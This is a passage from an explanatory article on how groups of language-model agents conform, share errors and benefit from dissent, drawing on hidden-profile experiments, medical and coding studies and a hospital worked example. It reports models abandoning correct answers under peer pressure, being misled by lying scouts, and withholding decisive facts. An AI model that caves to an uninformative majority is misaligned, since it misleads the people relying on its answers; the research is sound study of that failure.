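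To test whether the original premise could still affect the answer, the researchers artificially strengthened the activity associated with it in models that had given in. This brought back the original answer in 41 per cent of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8 and 9 per cent when they strengthened an unrelated premise. Strengthening the original premise had no effect in Gemma or Llama. So at least Qwen3.5-4B could still use the premise it had left unstated.

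The results come from simple facts that each model already knew, which made up 3 to 9 per cent of the facts in the source collection. Reading premises also didn't produce a better vote. When three copies of a model debated freely, the answers their internal activity favoured after one round were slightly less accurate than their stated answers.

### Facts that only one member knows

An agent can withhold a decisive fact without changing its vote. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts known to every member favour the wrong option and the facts favouring the right one are divided among the members. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight strengths and four weaknesses, while B and C had four of each.

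In one version, each student read about all of A's weaknesses but only two of A's strengths, and about all of B's strengths but only one of B's weaknesses. Each student was missing different information, so the group as a whole had all of it. Over the discussion, support for A fell from 25 to 20 per cent and support for B rose from 61 to 75 per cent. Another version split the students' initial preferences between B and C. Across both versions, 18 per cent of groups chose A, compared with 83 per cent of groups whose members had all read everything.

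Nobody in these groups had to hide anything or yield to pressure. Stasser and Titus explain the result by what people happen to mention. Suppose each member who knows a fact brings it up with probability $m$, independently of the others. A fact that $k$ members know then enters the discussion with probability

$$1-(1-m)^k.$$

If $m = 0.3$, a fact that all four know comes up 76 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows. Members also tend to mention facts that support their current choice, which makes such a fact even less likely to come up if it favours A. The students did this even though the instructions had warned them that others might have different information.

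*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks for AI agents. In one, four agents decide where to evacuate people. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The bridge looks safe until someone puts the two facts together. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts.

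To find out where the groups went wrong, the researchers made every agent list all its facts in its first message. On 18 of the tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 4 to 93 per cent and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17 to 98 per cent. The agents could use the facts once they had them, so the groups had failed because their agents did not share them. Larger groups shared less successfully. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, although the two sizes had different tasks.

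Most HiddenBench tasks were selected because GPT-4.1 usually solved them when it had all the facts and usually failed when some were missing. So they show that this failure can happen, but not how common it is in ordinary work.

Anthropic ran similar tests on newer models in August 2026. Groups of four agents chose between two options in decisions such as hiring someone or buying a property, with 400 episodes for each model. A majority voted for the better option about 85 per cent of the time in groups running on Claude Mythos 5, but only 17 to 36 per cent of the time in groups running on the other models, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The groups running on the other models therefore did worse than if one coin toss had decided for the whole group, which would have been right half the time.

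A group reaches the right answer only if the agent with the decisive fact realises that it matters and mentions it, and the others then trust that agent over the apparent consensus. The HiddenBench test suggests that the first step is the weak one. The second is harder to fix with a simple instruction, because making agents more willing to believe a lone report also makes them easier to deceive, and making them more sceptical has the opposite effect. Anthropic tested resistance to deception separately by having one of four scripted scouts lie about conditions that an agent could not see for itself. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a model can learn when to trust a lone source.

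Copies with identical contexts have no private facts to withhold. The problem arises when a developer gives each copy different documents or tools, which is also when a panel of copies benefits most from discussion.

### When following the majority is rational

Following a majority is often the sensible thing to do. Suppose an agent and three peers are each right 70 per cent of the time on questions with two answers, and their errors are independent. The agent chooses C and all three peers choose B. For independent voters only the majority's lead matters. B leads by two votes, so the odds in its favour are

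$$\left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^{3-1} \approx 5.4,$$

or about 84 per cent. The agent should switch even if nobody gives a reason. An agent that never deferred would be wrong far more often than necessary.

The calculation works because each peer's vote gives the agent new information. If two of the peers copied the third, the three votes count as one, and B and C are equally likely. The value of deferring also depends on how accurate the peers are. Hao and colleagues ran an experiment in which they chose the answers of four peers. GPT-4o was right 89 per cent of the time when three peers were right, but 14 per cent when one was.

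Copies with the same context supply very little of this information. In the earlier example, the model's favourite answer is right on 90 per cent of questions, and each copy gives that answer 95 per cent of the time. If three other copies outvote one, their answer is right about 90 per cent of the time, so the lone copy should still switch. But the vote shows only that the lone copy's answer was probably a random slip. If thirty copies outvoted it, their answer would still be right about 90 per cent of the time. The developer could have corrected the slip by counting the first votes, without any discussion.

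Real models also defer to uninformative sources. In a smaller test with two open models, Hu and Qu labelled the six lines asserting a wrong answer as coming from an "unrelated random string", which a rational agent would have ignored, but the models still abandoned 52 per cent of their correct answers. In another test with the same two models, a single line with no speaker overturned 92 per cent of correct answers, while six lines from six differently named speakers overturned 63 per cent. If the models had been responding to the number of independent sources, the six speakers should have overturned more answers than the single line.

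Deferring is also a mistake when an agent knows something the majority doesn't. The copy with the blood test may face seven competent votes for option B, but the other seven voted without having read the result. The copy should report the result first, then give weight to the answers the others give after reading it.

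## Telling sound agreement from shared error

When eight copies all choose option B in a first vote, the count is the same whether B is right or wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, explains why agreement is harder to test than disagreement. If two judges give different verdicts on the same work, we can conclude that at least one is wrong without knowing the right verdict. But if they agree, logic alone cannot show whether both are right or both are wrong.

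A test can instead examine the reasons behind the answers or how the copies respond to a challenge. If the copies disagreed at first, the record of how they reached unanimity can also help.

### Rewording the question

An easy way to challenge a model is to ask it the same question in different ways and see whether its answer changes. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tried this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets of finance questions, three of them from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as shuffling the options, paraphrasing, translating or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants of each kind. They scored how consistent the model's answers were on a scale from 0 to 1.

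Accepting only answers that scored at least 0.8 lowered the error rate from 8.7 to 5.8 per cent. But 60 per cent of the wrong answers still passed, and in 78 per cent of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. Rewording exposes answers that depend on the wording, and most of these errors did not depend on it.

Models that reason at length may disagree even less when they are wrong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared models with reasoning mode on and off, over 74,944 samples. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on.

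### Comparing the reasons

Wang and colleagues designed two tests for the unanimous first votes in their medical system. One compares the copies' written reasons. The researchers expected these reasons to cite the same mechanism when the agreement was sound, and to be made up and differ from copy to copy when the copies shared an error.

The software shortens each copy's reasoning to its concluding claim. It searches the last five sentences for words such as "therefore" or "best" and keeps up to three sentences that contain one. If there are none, it keeps the final sentence. A small model trained to judge whether one statement implies another then estimates the probability $e_{ij}$ that claim $i$ implies claim $j$. Eight copies make 28 pairs, and the score is the average over these pairs of

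$$\min(e_{ij}, e_{ji}),$$

so a pair scores highly only if each claim implies the other.

The researchers measure how well such a score works using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct unanimous answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect test has an AUROC of 1 and a coin toss has 0.5. Any measure that uses only the votes also gets 0.5, because it gives every unanimous answer the same score. Comparing the reasons reached 0.587 on MedQA and 0.613 on the medical questions of MMLU-Pro, only slightly better than a coin toss.

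Agents that share a misconception can also share a justification for it, and their reasons then support one another as well as they would for a right answer. In one of the study's cases, a patient who had spent a week in hospital after a stroke developed pneumonia. All eight copies reasoned as if the patient had caught it outside hospital, and blamed *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a common cause of pneumonia caught that way. The right answer was *Staphylococcus aureus*.

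Agents can also agree on the right answer but give conflicting reasons for it. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) describes three agents that all correctly recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give mutually incompatible accounts of how it works. At least two of the agents must be wrong about the drug, even though all three are right to recommend it. Reasons can also differ without conflicting, and such differences can support a conclusion, just as two valid proofs make a theorem more credible than one. A score that rewards reasons only when they imply one another penalizes both kinds of difference.

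Wang and Yang measure contradiction and similarity separately. They split each agent's reasoning into steps and match every step with the closest one from each other agent that chose the same answer. In their main experiment, three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B answered medical questions and then debated for one round. On MedQA, the share of matched steps that contradicted each other fell from 10.4 to 3.5 per cent, but average similarity also fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.79. On a second question set with more answer options, contradictions fell from 14.4 to 5.4 per cent and similarity from 0.80 to 0.77. The copies seem to have dropped the steps that clashed without adopting a common argument.

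The fall in contradictions is uncertain, however, because the comparison left out the roughly 15 per cent of questions on which no two copies agreed after the debate. If those questions all counted as contradictory, contradictions would be more common after debate than among copies that never debated.

Wang and Yang also tried a stricter prompt that required each copy to name a medical fact behind every claim and state whether it agreed with particular claims by the others. During these debates, the similarity of the copies' reasoning rose from 0.84 to 0.91 on both question sets. Accuracy was 2.4 percentage points lower than with ordinary debate, a difference that could be due to chance. Agents can therefore come to reason more similarly without becoming more accurate.

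### Searching for evidence against the answer

In the other test by Wang and colleagues, the system looks for evidence that the unanimous answer is wrong. The model, prompted to act as a sceptical medical expert, writes two to four search queries, and the system retrieves up to eight documents. All eight copies then answer again with these documents in the prompt, along with an instruction to weigh the challenge seriously but change their answer only if the evidence warrants it. The keep rate is the share of copies that stay with the original answer.

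In the pneumonia case, the queries were about infections that patients catch in hospital, and all eight copies switched to the right answer. Across three question sets, the majority abandoned 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of wrong unanimous answers and 3.3 to 5.5 per cent of right ones.

The copies were responding to the content of the documents. On MedQA, the instruction without any documents overturned none of the 746 unanimous votes, and unrelated documents overturned 1 per cent of the wrong ones. The retrieved evidence with a neutral instruction overturned 12.0 per cent of the wrong votes and 3.6 per cent of the right ones, almost as many as the full test. But models differ in how easily they change their answers. Llama 3.1 8B changed up to 54 per cent of its wrong unanimous answers, but also up to 28 per cent of its right ones.

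Most of the errors survive the challenge. The table converts the MedQA percentages into numbers of answers.

| Unanimous answer | Majority abandoned it | Majority kept it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 27 | 619 | 646 |
| Wrong | 14 | 86 | 100 |

About a third of the abandoned answers were wrong, so an abandoned answer is worth checking. But 12.2 per cent of the answers that survived the test were also wrong, only slightly below the 13.4 per cent before it. One likely reason is that the model with the misconception also writes the search queries and interprets the results.

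The keep rate is more informative than the majority's decision, since an answer that only five of eight copies keep is less reliable than one that all eight keep. On MedQA, the keep rate alone had an AUROC of 0.642, and combining it with the comparison of reasons raised this to 0.685. The combination reached 0.688 on MMLU-Pro medicine.

The average log-probability that the model assigned to its own tokens takes much less compute and did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.680 on the unanimous MedQA votes. Combining it with the other two scores gave 0.730. Across all MedQA questions, including those with split votes, the same signal scored 0.400, below the 0.5 expected from chance. Developers should therefore test any such signal separately on unanimous votes.

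For the full set of questions, Wang and colleagues also built a score from 34 features of the record, such as how often the leading answer changed and how long a minority lasted. Its AUROC on MedQA was 0.696. The winning share of the first vote reached 0.677 without any of the later rounds, so saving the first vote gives most of the benefit.

### Setting a threshold

AUROC measures how well a confidence signal ranks answers, but how many errors get through depends on where the developer sets the threshold. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* therefore recommends judging confidence signals by the decisions they lead to.

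Wang and colleagues set their threshold on questions with known answers. The developer chooses a maximum error rate $\alpha$ for the answers the system acts on, and the software tries 20 thresholds. For each one it counts the $n$ answers that score above the threshold and the $E$ errors among them, then calculates

$$P\left(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le E\right),$$

the probability of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were $\alpha$. A threshold passes only if this probability is below 0.00125. The limit is so strict because the software runs 40 such tests, 20 on unanimous votes and 20 on split votes that later converged, and the chance of any false pass has to stay below 5 per cent. Among the thresholds that pass, the software uses the one that accepts the most answers. If $\alpha$ is 15 per cent and 200 answers score above a threshold, no more than 15 of them may be wrong.

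This guarantee covers the answers the system acts on, whereas the conformal rule for ending a debate covers all questions together. With $\alpha$ at 15 per cent, the system accepted 55 per cent of the unanimous MedQA answers, and 9.0 per cent of those were wrong. At these rates, the system would accept about 413 of all 746 unanimous answers, including 37 of the 100 errors. A doctor would receive the rest, of which 63 would be wrong and 270 right.

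The 15 per cent target was easy to meet, since only 13.4 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong to begin with. With more calibration questions, the researchers also met a 10 per cent target, but only for 22 per cent of the unanimous answers.

A threshold can also fail for part of the caseload. In emergency medicine, 26 per cent of 42 unanimous answers were wrong, as were 19 per cent of those the system accepted. An emergency department would need a threshold set on its own cases.

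### When a minority should win

If even one copy disagrees, a system can compare the arguments on each side instead of counting votes. Yang and colleagues combine the agents' reasoning into a tree that merges steps with the same meaning and branches where the reasoning diverges. At each branch, an auditor model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each side, then picks the side with the stronger argument. In one arithmetic problem, it rejected a branch that had counted a person the problem never mentioned. The researchers trained the auditor on examples in which the number of supporters did not indicate the right answer.

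When the majority was wrong and a minority was right, the auditor chose the right answer 65 per cent of the time on school arithmetic and 82 per cent on competition mathematics. An AI judge that read the complete solutions did so only 7 per cent of the time on school arithmetic. The auditor also overturned correct majorities, 3 per cent of them on school arithmetic and 8 per cent on competition mathematics. With the strongest model tested, whose majorities were seldom wrong, the auditor improved on a majority vote by less than one percentage point.

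*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the record of a debate to decide when to overrule the majority. Three models from different developers debated 1,754 questions, and 686 of the debates ended in a 2–1 split. The dissenter was right in 175 of those splits. The researchers trained a classifier made of decision trees to recognise these cases from 22 features. Fourteen came from the debate record, such as how often agents endorsed the reasoning on each side, and the other eight drew on GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments.

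The classifier overruled the majority 48 times, correctly in 39 cases, for a net gain of 30 correct answers, or 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. When GPT-4o read the debates and decided instead, it chose a correct minority answer over the majority's 70 times but rejected a correct majority answer 94 times. The classifier's gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each question set using the same predictions they used to measure the gain. With the best single threshold for all the sets, the gain was 1.1 points.

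These methods depend on at least one agent disagreeing. The classifier leaves unanimous votes unchanged, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their tree helps little when all the agents follow the same wrong reasoning. On about 275 of the 1,754 debate questions, none of the three models gave the right answer, so choosing among their answers could not have produced it.

### What diversity measures track

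A developer might try to avoid shared errors by choosing panel members that often disagree. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) examined whether five diversity measures identify good panels or merely reflect their members' accuracy.

For two voters, let $s$ be the share of questions that only one of them gets right, and $d$ the share that both get wrong. If $\bar{p}$ is their average accuracy, then

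$$1-\bar{p} = d + \tfrac{1}{2}s.$$

Less accurate voters tend to look more diverse. Two independent voters who are each right 90 per cent of the time differ on 18 per cent of questions. If each is right only 60 per cent of the time, they differ on 48 per cent, although they are no more independent.

Kim formed all 31,900 possible panels of two to four members from 30 models and compared each panel's majority vote with its best member on MMLU-Pro. In panels of three, $s + d$ had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the members' average error rate, so it measured almost nothing besides that rate. Panels that scored higher on $s$ or on $s + d$ gained less from voting. The majority beat the best member in 10 per cent of the three-model panels, or in 19 per cent if Kim picked the best member using a separate half of the questions.

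After accounting for accuracy, Kim found that only $d$ had a stable relationship with the benefit of voting. The more questions two members both got wrong, the less the panel gained. The correlation was modest, at $-0.43$, and it was weaker on hard questions.

The equation is more useful for copies of one model, because they are all equally accurate. The earlier model, which answers yes-or-no questions, is right 86 per cent of the time and gives its most common answer to a question 95 per cent of the time. Two copies differ on 9.5 per cent of questions, so they are both wrong on $14 - 4.75 = 9.25$ per cent. If their errors were independent, two copies with the same accuracy would differ on 24 per cent and both be wrong on only 2 per cent. A developer who knows the average accuracy can therefore calculate the rate of shared errors from the rate of disagreement, but can't tell which questions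 both copies get wrong.

### A worked procedure

Suppose the hospital has 2,000 past drug questions with known answers. It puts each question to eight copies that can't see one another's answers, and saves the votes, reasons, prompts and sources. Each copy is right 90 per cent of the time. The panel is unanimous on 1,400 questions and wrong on 100 of those.

Eight independent voters with this accuracy would be unanimous on only about 860 questions. This dissent deficit may come from easy questions as well as shared errors, and Sasahara and colleagues add that a small deficit may be sampling error. The hospital can count the 100 errors because it knows the answers to these questions, so the comparison is more useful on new ones. If the unanimous share rises from 70 to 85 per cent, the questions may have become easier, or the copies may all have started retrieving the same document.

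To check whether the first votes were blind, the hospital can also put each question to the model many times in separate sessions. This gives a question-by-question baseline like the one in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. If the panel agrees noticeably more often than the baseline predicts, answers may be leaking from one copy to another.

Next, the hospital challenges the 1,400 unanimous answers. The table shows what would happen at the rates Wang and colleagues found on MedQA, assuming a pharmacist catches every error.

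| What the pharmacist checks | Answers checked | Errors caught | Errors accepted | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 7.1% |
| Answers the majority abandons | 69 | 14 | 86 | 6.5% |
| Answers below the calibrated threshold | 606 | 63 | 37 | 4.7% |
| Every unanimous answer | 1,400 | 100 | 0 | 0% |

Moving from the second row to the third adds 537 checks and catches 49 more errors, or about 11 extra checks for each extra error caught. That may be worthwhile for a dangerous drug but not for a choice between two mild painkillers.

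Another model can provide a cheaper outside check, but it may share the error. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked at questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6 per cent of them. Zhang and colleagues compared stronger models on 4,264 test items, each pairing a question with one kind of alteration. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong on 159 of them, about 3.5 times as many as the researchers expected from independent models. Some of that excess may come from questions that are hard for any model.

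A second model can help without answering the question. Tan and colleagues had it read the first model's answer, then trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activity to recognise errors. Combining this with a similar classifier for the first model raised the AUROC for repeated errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. A method based on the consistency of the samples scored 0.36–0.54. The hospital would need questions with known answers to train the classifiers, and access to the internal activity of both models.

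The pharmacist's judgement may not be independent either. Wang and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a language model's wrong suggestions lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the physicians had training in using AI. The pharmacist should therefore choose a drug before seeing the panel's answer.

The pharmacist should also check some answers that passed every test, because all the remaining errors are among them. Zhang and colleagues recommend measuring the error rate on a small sample with known answers before relying on agreement in a new field. If the pharmacist checks 59 accepted answers chosen at random and finds no errors, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong.

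## Productive dissent and how to introduce it

A panel whose members all give the same wrong answer can't correct it until at least one of them disagrees. Developers can produce disagreement in many ways, but much of it is useless. Productive dissent raises the chance of a correct group answer by adding evidence or arguments the group lacked. For example, one of the hospital's copies might report a blood test that rules out option B or, without any new facts, notice that the others have miscalculated the dose.

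Random variation seldom produces productive dissent. Raising the temperature makes copies of a model disagree more often, but a copy that departs from the usual answer by chance has often just made a mistake. Occasionally a random departure is productive because it leads to a sound argument that the other copies can check.

Qian found that telling an agent to be contrarian mostly changes its tone. Even when instructed to be hostile, pairs of copies of the same model leaned towards agreement in 71 per cent of replies and towards disagreement in only 12 per cent. Groups of models from different families leaned towards disagreement in 44 per cent of replies.

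Agents can also disagree about values. Two copies may predict the same effects from a drug, but one may put more weight on a longer life and the other on avoiding side effects. More evidence wouldn't settle this, and a majority vote wouldn't show which copy is right. The useful response is to tell the patient about the choice.

### Dissent in human groups

Asch found that when one other person in the group gave the right answer, participants made the majority's mistake about a quarter as often as when the rest of the group was unanimous. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth says that a challenger frees people from a unanimous majority even when the challenger is wrong.

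Other evidence on challengers who are wrong is mixed. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) cites a 1969 study by Vernon Allen and John Levine. In that study, a partner who gave the participant's own answer lowered conformity on every type of question, but a dissenter with a more extreme answer lowered it only on some.

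An ally helps people who already know the right answer stick to it. If everyone in the group is wrong, dissent has to make them reconsider. Nemeth tested whether a devil's advocate, someone told to argue against the group, does this as well as a sincere dissenter. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the experiment. Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments that seemed to come from other participants but that the researchers had written in advance. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the sum should be low, and a third, B, argued for a high one. Some participants believed B was sincere, and others believed the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both cases.

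The devil's advocate mostly led participants to think of more support for the view they already held. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) followed this up by measuring the number and quality of participants' solutions. The study also varied whether participants knew the devil's advocate's real opinion. Sincere dissent worked better than every version of the devil's advocate role.

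Since B's arguments stayed the same in the first experiment, the difference must have come from what participants believed about B. Language models may not respond to sincerity the way people do, so the result is a reason to test assigned critics in AI groups rather than rule them out.

Assigned dissent can help people too. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) cites reviews in which devil's advocacy improved group decisions, but notes that the procedure's structure might explain the benefit. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro) compares devil's advocacy with dialectical inquiry, another formal way of introducing dissent, in 25 groups working on a planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer.

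Schulz-Hardt and colleagues studied whether sincere dissent helps a group use facts that only one member knows. Earlier evidence was unclear. When Stasser and Titus split students' initial preferences between the two weaker candidates, 12 per cent of groups chose the best candidate. When the students' information favoured a single weaker candidate, 24 per cent did. In a 2002 study by Brodbeck and others, groups of three did far better when every member preferred a different option. But there were only three options, so one member of each of these groups favoured the right one from the start.

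The 2006 experiment avoided this problem by giving 135 three-person groups a choice of four job candidates, so all three members could disagree without anyone favouring the best candidate. Groups whose members started with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups whose members had different wrong preferences did significantly better, and groups in which one member already favoured the best candidate did better still. It made no difference whether one member dissented or all three disagreed. Dissent helped mainly by making the discussion more intensive, and partly by making it less biased.

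A dissenter can therefore be wrong and still help, if the argument brings out facts that the group hadn't shared.

### Conformity or shared bias?

An intervention can stop agents from adopting one another's answers without making their own answers any better. The table separates these two effects.

| Intervention | Effect on conformity | Effect on shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Blind first votes | Prevent it in the first vote | None |
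| Different evidence | None by itself | Lowers bias that comes from the evidence |
| Different models | May weaken it | Lowers it partly |
| An assigned critic | Lowers it if the critic supports the right answer | Lowers it only if the critic finds a good argument |
| A reviewer that has not seen the discussion | Prevents it in the review | Little, if the reviewer is another copy |
| An outside check, such as running code | The result doesn't depend on the votes | Lowers it on whatever the check measures |

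Blind first votes are the easiest of these to add, because the software only has to withhold the other answers. To measure how many correct answers this could protect, Hussain and Nielbo told 23 open models that a group of peers had unanimously chosen a particular wrong answer. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the models switched to that answer on 22.8 per cent of the questions they had got right alone. On SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, the figure was 71.0 per cent.

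If discussion follows the first vote, it may help not to announce any consensus. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 400 humanities questions that it answered correctly on its own. After reading three anonymous arguments for the same wrong answer, it switched to a wrong answer on 36 per cent of the questions. Adding a line saying that all three perspectives agreed raised this to 81 per cent.

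### Different evidence and different models

Giving the copies different evidence can reduce a shared bias if the bias comes from what they have read. If half of the hospital's copies read the current guidelines and the other half read recent safety reports, one out-of-date article no longer misleads all eight. Neither different evidence nor different job titles will correct a misconception the copies learned in training.

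In *Refute-or-Promote*, Agarwal (2026) gave agents different starting evidence to look for defects in security software, compilers and technical standards. Some agents started from past defects, others from recently edited code or the text of a standard, and they searched separate parts of each target. Other agents then tried to refute their findings. Over 31 days, this process rejected about 79 per cent of some 171 suspected defects.

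At least one of the rejections was wrong. The agents unanimously dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to need at least 174 megabytes of data. An agent with a different task, searching for other combinations of dimensions, found a trigger of only 4.8 kilobytes. The flaw is now on the public list of known vulnerabilities only because a person overrode the agents' decision.

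Models from different developers share many errors, but a second model can still catch some that copies of the first one miss. In Agarwal's work on libfuse, a library for building file systems, a model from another family found mistakes in 3 of 19 fixes that the first family's agents had approved, as well as three bugs that those agents had missed. Across all the targets, critics from another family made only about 3 per cent of the rejections, although they saw only what had passed the earlier stages. Agarwal did not run the process with individual stages removed, so how much each one contributed is uncertain. Okawa found that mixing models can also weaken a biased consensus.

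### Critics that are right and critics that are wrong

The most direct way to introduce dissent is to assign a critic. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested the effect of a correct critic on Llama 3.1 8B when it had already answered correctly. In one version, three other models all argued for the same wrong answer. In the second, one of the three argued for the correct answer instead. The researchers also varied whether the arguments appeared as a user's message, as Llama's own earlier messages or as the output of a software tool. The table shows how often Llama abandoned its correct answer.

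| How the arguments appeared | Three peers wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | 75.75% | 5.25% |
| Llama's own earlier messages | 97.75% | 24.50% |
| Output of a tool | 97.75% | 44.25% |

A single correct peer reduced the rate of switches to a wrong answer by 54 to 73 percentage points. In further tests, stating the right answer without an argument had 80 to 90 per cent of the full effect, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the quality of the argument.

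The protection was weaker when a larger majority's arguments appeared as Llama's own messages. With three wrong peers and one correct one, Llama still switched 60 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the same arguments came from a user.

These results are about conformity. Llama could already answer every question, and the researchers knew which answer the critic should defend. A developer usually doesn't know this, and a critic that supports a copy's wrong answer might make the copy just as likely to keep it. Warning the model about its peers worked less consistently. The best warning cut wrong switches by 65 points in the situation it was designed for, but only 28 points when the peers gave no arguments and 14 when there were no peers.

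In Hussain and Nielbo's tests of 23 models, hearing the right answer mattered much more than breaking the unanimity. Conformity was 22.8 per cent on MMLU and 71.0 per cent on SimpleQA when the group was unanimously wrong, and fell to 15.3 and 54.9 per cent when one dissenter gave the correct answer. When a devil's advocate proposed a second wrong answer instead, the models kept only 1.5 percentage points more of their correct MMLU answers than they did against the unanimous group, a difference that could be due to chance. Fourteen of the models kept fewer.

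One dissenter can increase conformity instead of reducing it. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), the conformity rate of Qwen2-72B rose from 30.0 to 39.9 per cent when the majority shrank from six agents to five. In another test, Llama 3 70B behaved more like Asch's participants, and its conformity rate fell from 69.9 to 32.6 per cent as the majority shrank from six to three.

Instructions that make a model more independent also make it harder to correct. Reflection, the strongest earlier method that Hussain and Nielbo tested, increased by 7.9 percentage points the share of correct MMLU answers that models kept. But when the models were wrong and a unanimous group was right, they adopted the group's answer 15.3 percentage points less often. Every quick-answer method that clearly helped models keep correct answers also made them less likely to adopt the group's answer when the group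 was right.

Asking the models to work through the problem before answering sometimes avoided the trade-off between keeping correct answers and accepting corrections. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can derive the answer, they kept 7.2 points more of their correct answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections. Reasoning gave them something to compare with their peers' claims. Reasoning made little difference in subjects that depend on recall. On GPQA, where the models often failed to reach a correct derivation, it made them less willing to accept corrections.

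### When a critic always objects

A critic told to oppose every answer will oppose many correct ones. Suppose the hospital's panel answers 1,000 questions, each with four possible drugs, and its first majority vote is right on 900. After each vote, the critic argues for a different drug. The panel then abandons 10 per cent of its right answers and 40 per cent of its wrong ones. It replaces half of those abandoned wrong answers with the right drug and the other half with another wrong one.

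With the critic, the panel loses 90 correct answers and gains only 20, so its accuracy falls from 90 to 83 per cent. Accuracy falls even though the panel is four times as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one, because it started with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

The table compares this critic with one that objects only when it finds a specific problem. The selective critic objects to 10 per cent of right answers and 60 per cent of wrong ones, and the panel responds to each objection as before.

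| | No critic | Critic that always objects | Selective critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections to right answers | 0 | 900 | 90 |
| Objections to wrong answers | 0 | 100 | 60 |
| Right answers lost | 0 | 90 | 9 |
| Right answers gained | 0 | 20 | 12 |
| Final accuracy | 90.0% | 83.0% | 90.3% |

The earlier break-even rule for debate extends to critics. As before, $a$ is the accuracy of the first vote, but $c$ and $k$ are now the chances that an objection overturns a right answer or corrects a wrong one. If the critic objects to right answers with probability $d_R$ and to wrong ones with probability $d_W$, accuracy changes by

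$$(1-a)\,d_W\,k - a\,d_R\,c.$$

Here $c = 0.1$ and $k = 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. A critic that always objects has $d_R = d_W = 1$, so the change is positive only if the first vote is right less than two-thirds of the time. A panel whose first vote is right more often than that needs a critic that can stay silent.

The selective critic adds only three correct answers to the panel's total, but its objections are useful to the pharmacist. Disputed answers are right 60 per cent of the time, and undisputed ones about 95 per cent. By checking the 150 disputed answers, the pharmacist would see 60 of the 100 errors. The other critic disputes all 1,000 answers, so its objections don't help the pharmacist decide which ones to check.

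### A reviewer that has not seen the discussion

A reviewer with a fresh context sees the finished work but not the conversation that produced it, so earlier arguments can't sway it. If the reviewer is another copy of the same model, it may still repeat the same mistakes.

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested such reviewers on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. All the reviewers were instances of Claude Opus 4.6. The last column gives the F1 score, which combines the other two figures and is high only when both are high.

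| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Reports that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, sees only the work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, also sees the original prompt | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, two reviews | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

The fresh reviewer reliably outperformed only a second review in the same session. Its small lead over a single review in the same session could be due to chance. Song originally reported a clear advantage over all three alternatives, but narrowed the claim after excluding a run with unverifiable records and comparing results across the remaining runs.

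Even the fresh reviewer made about 2.2 false reports for every planted error it found. Some of the "false" reports may describe real problems that Song hadn't planted, but a person would still have to check them. *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) tested several ways of adding a second round of review, including a completely fresh one, and found that one round worked best.

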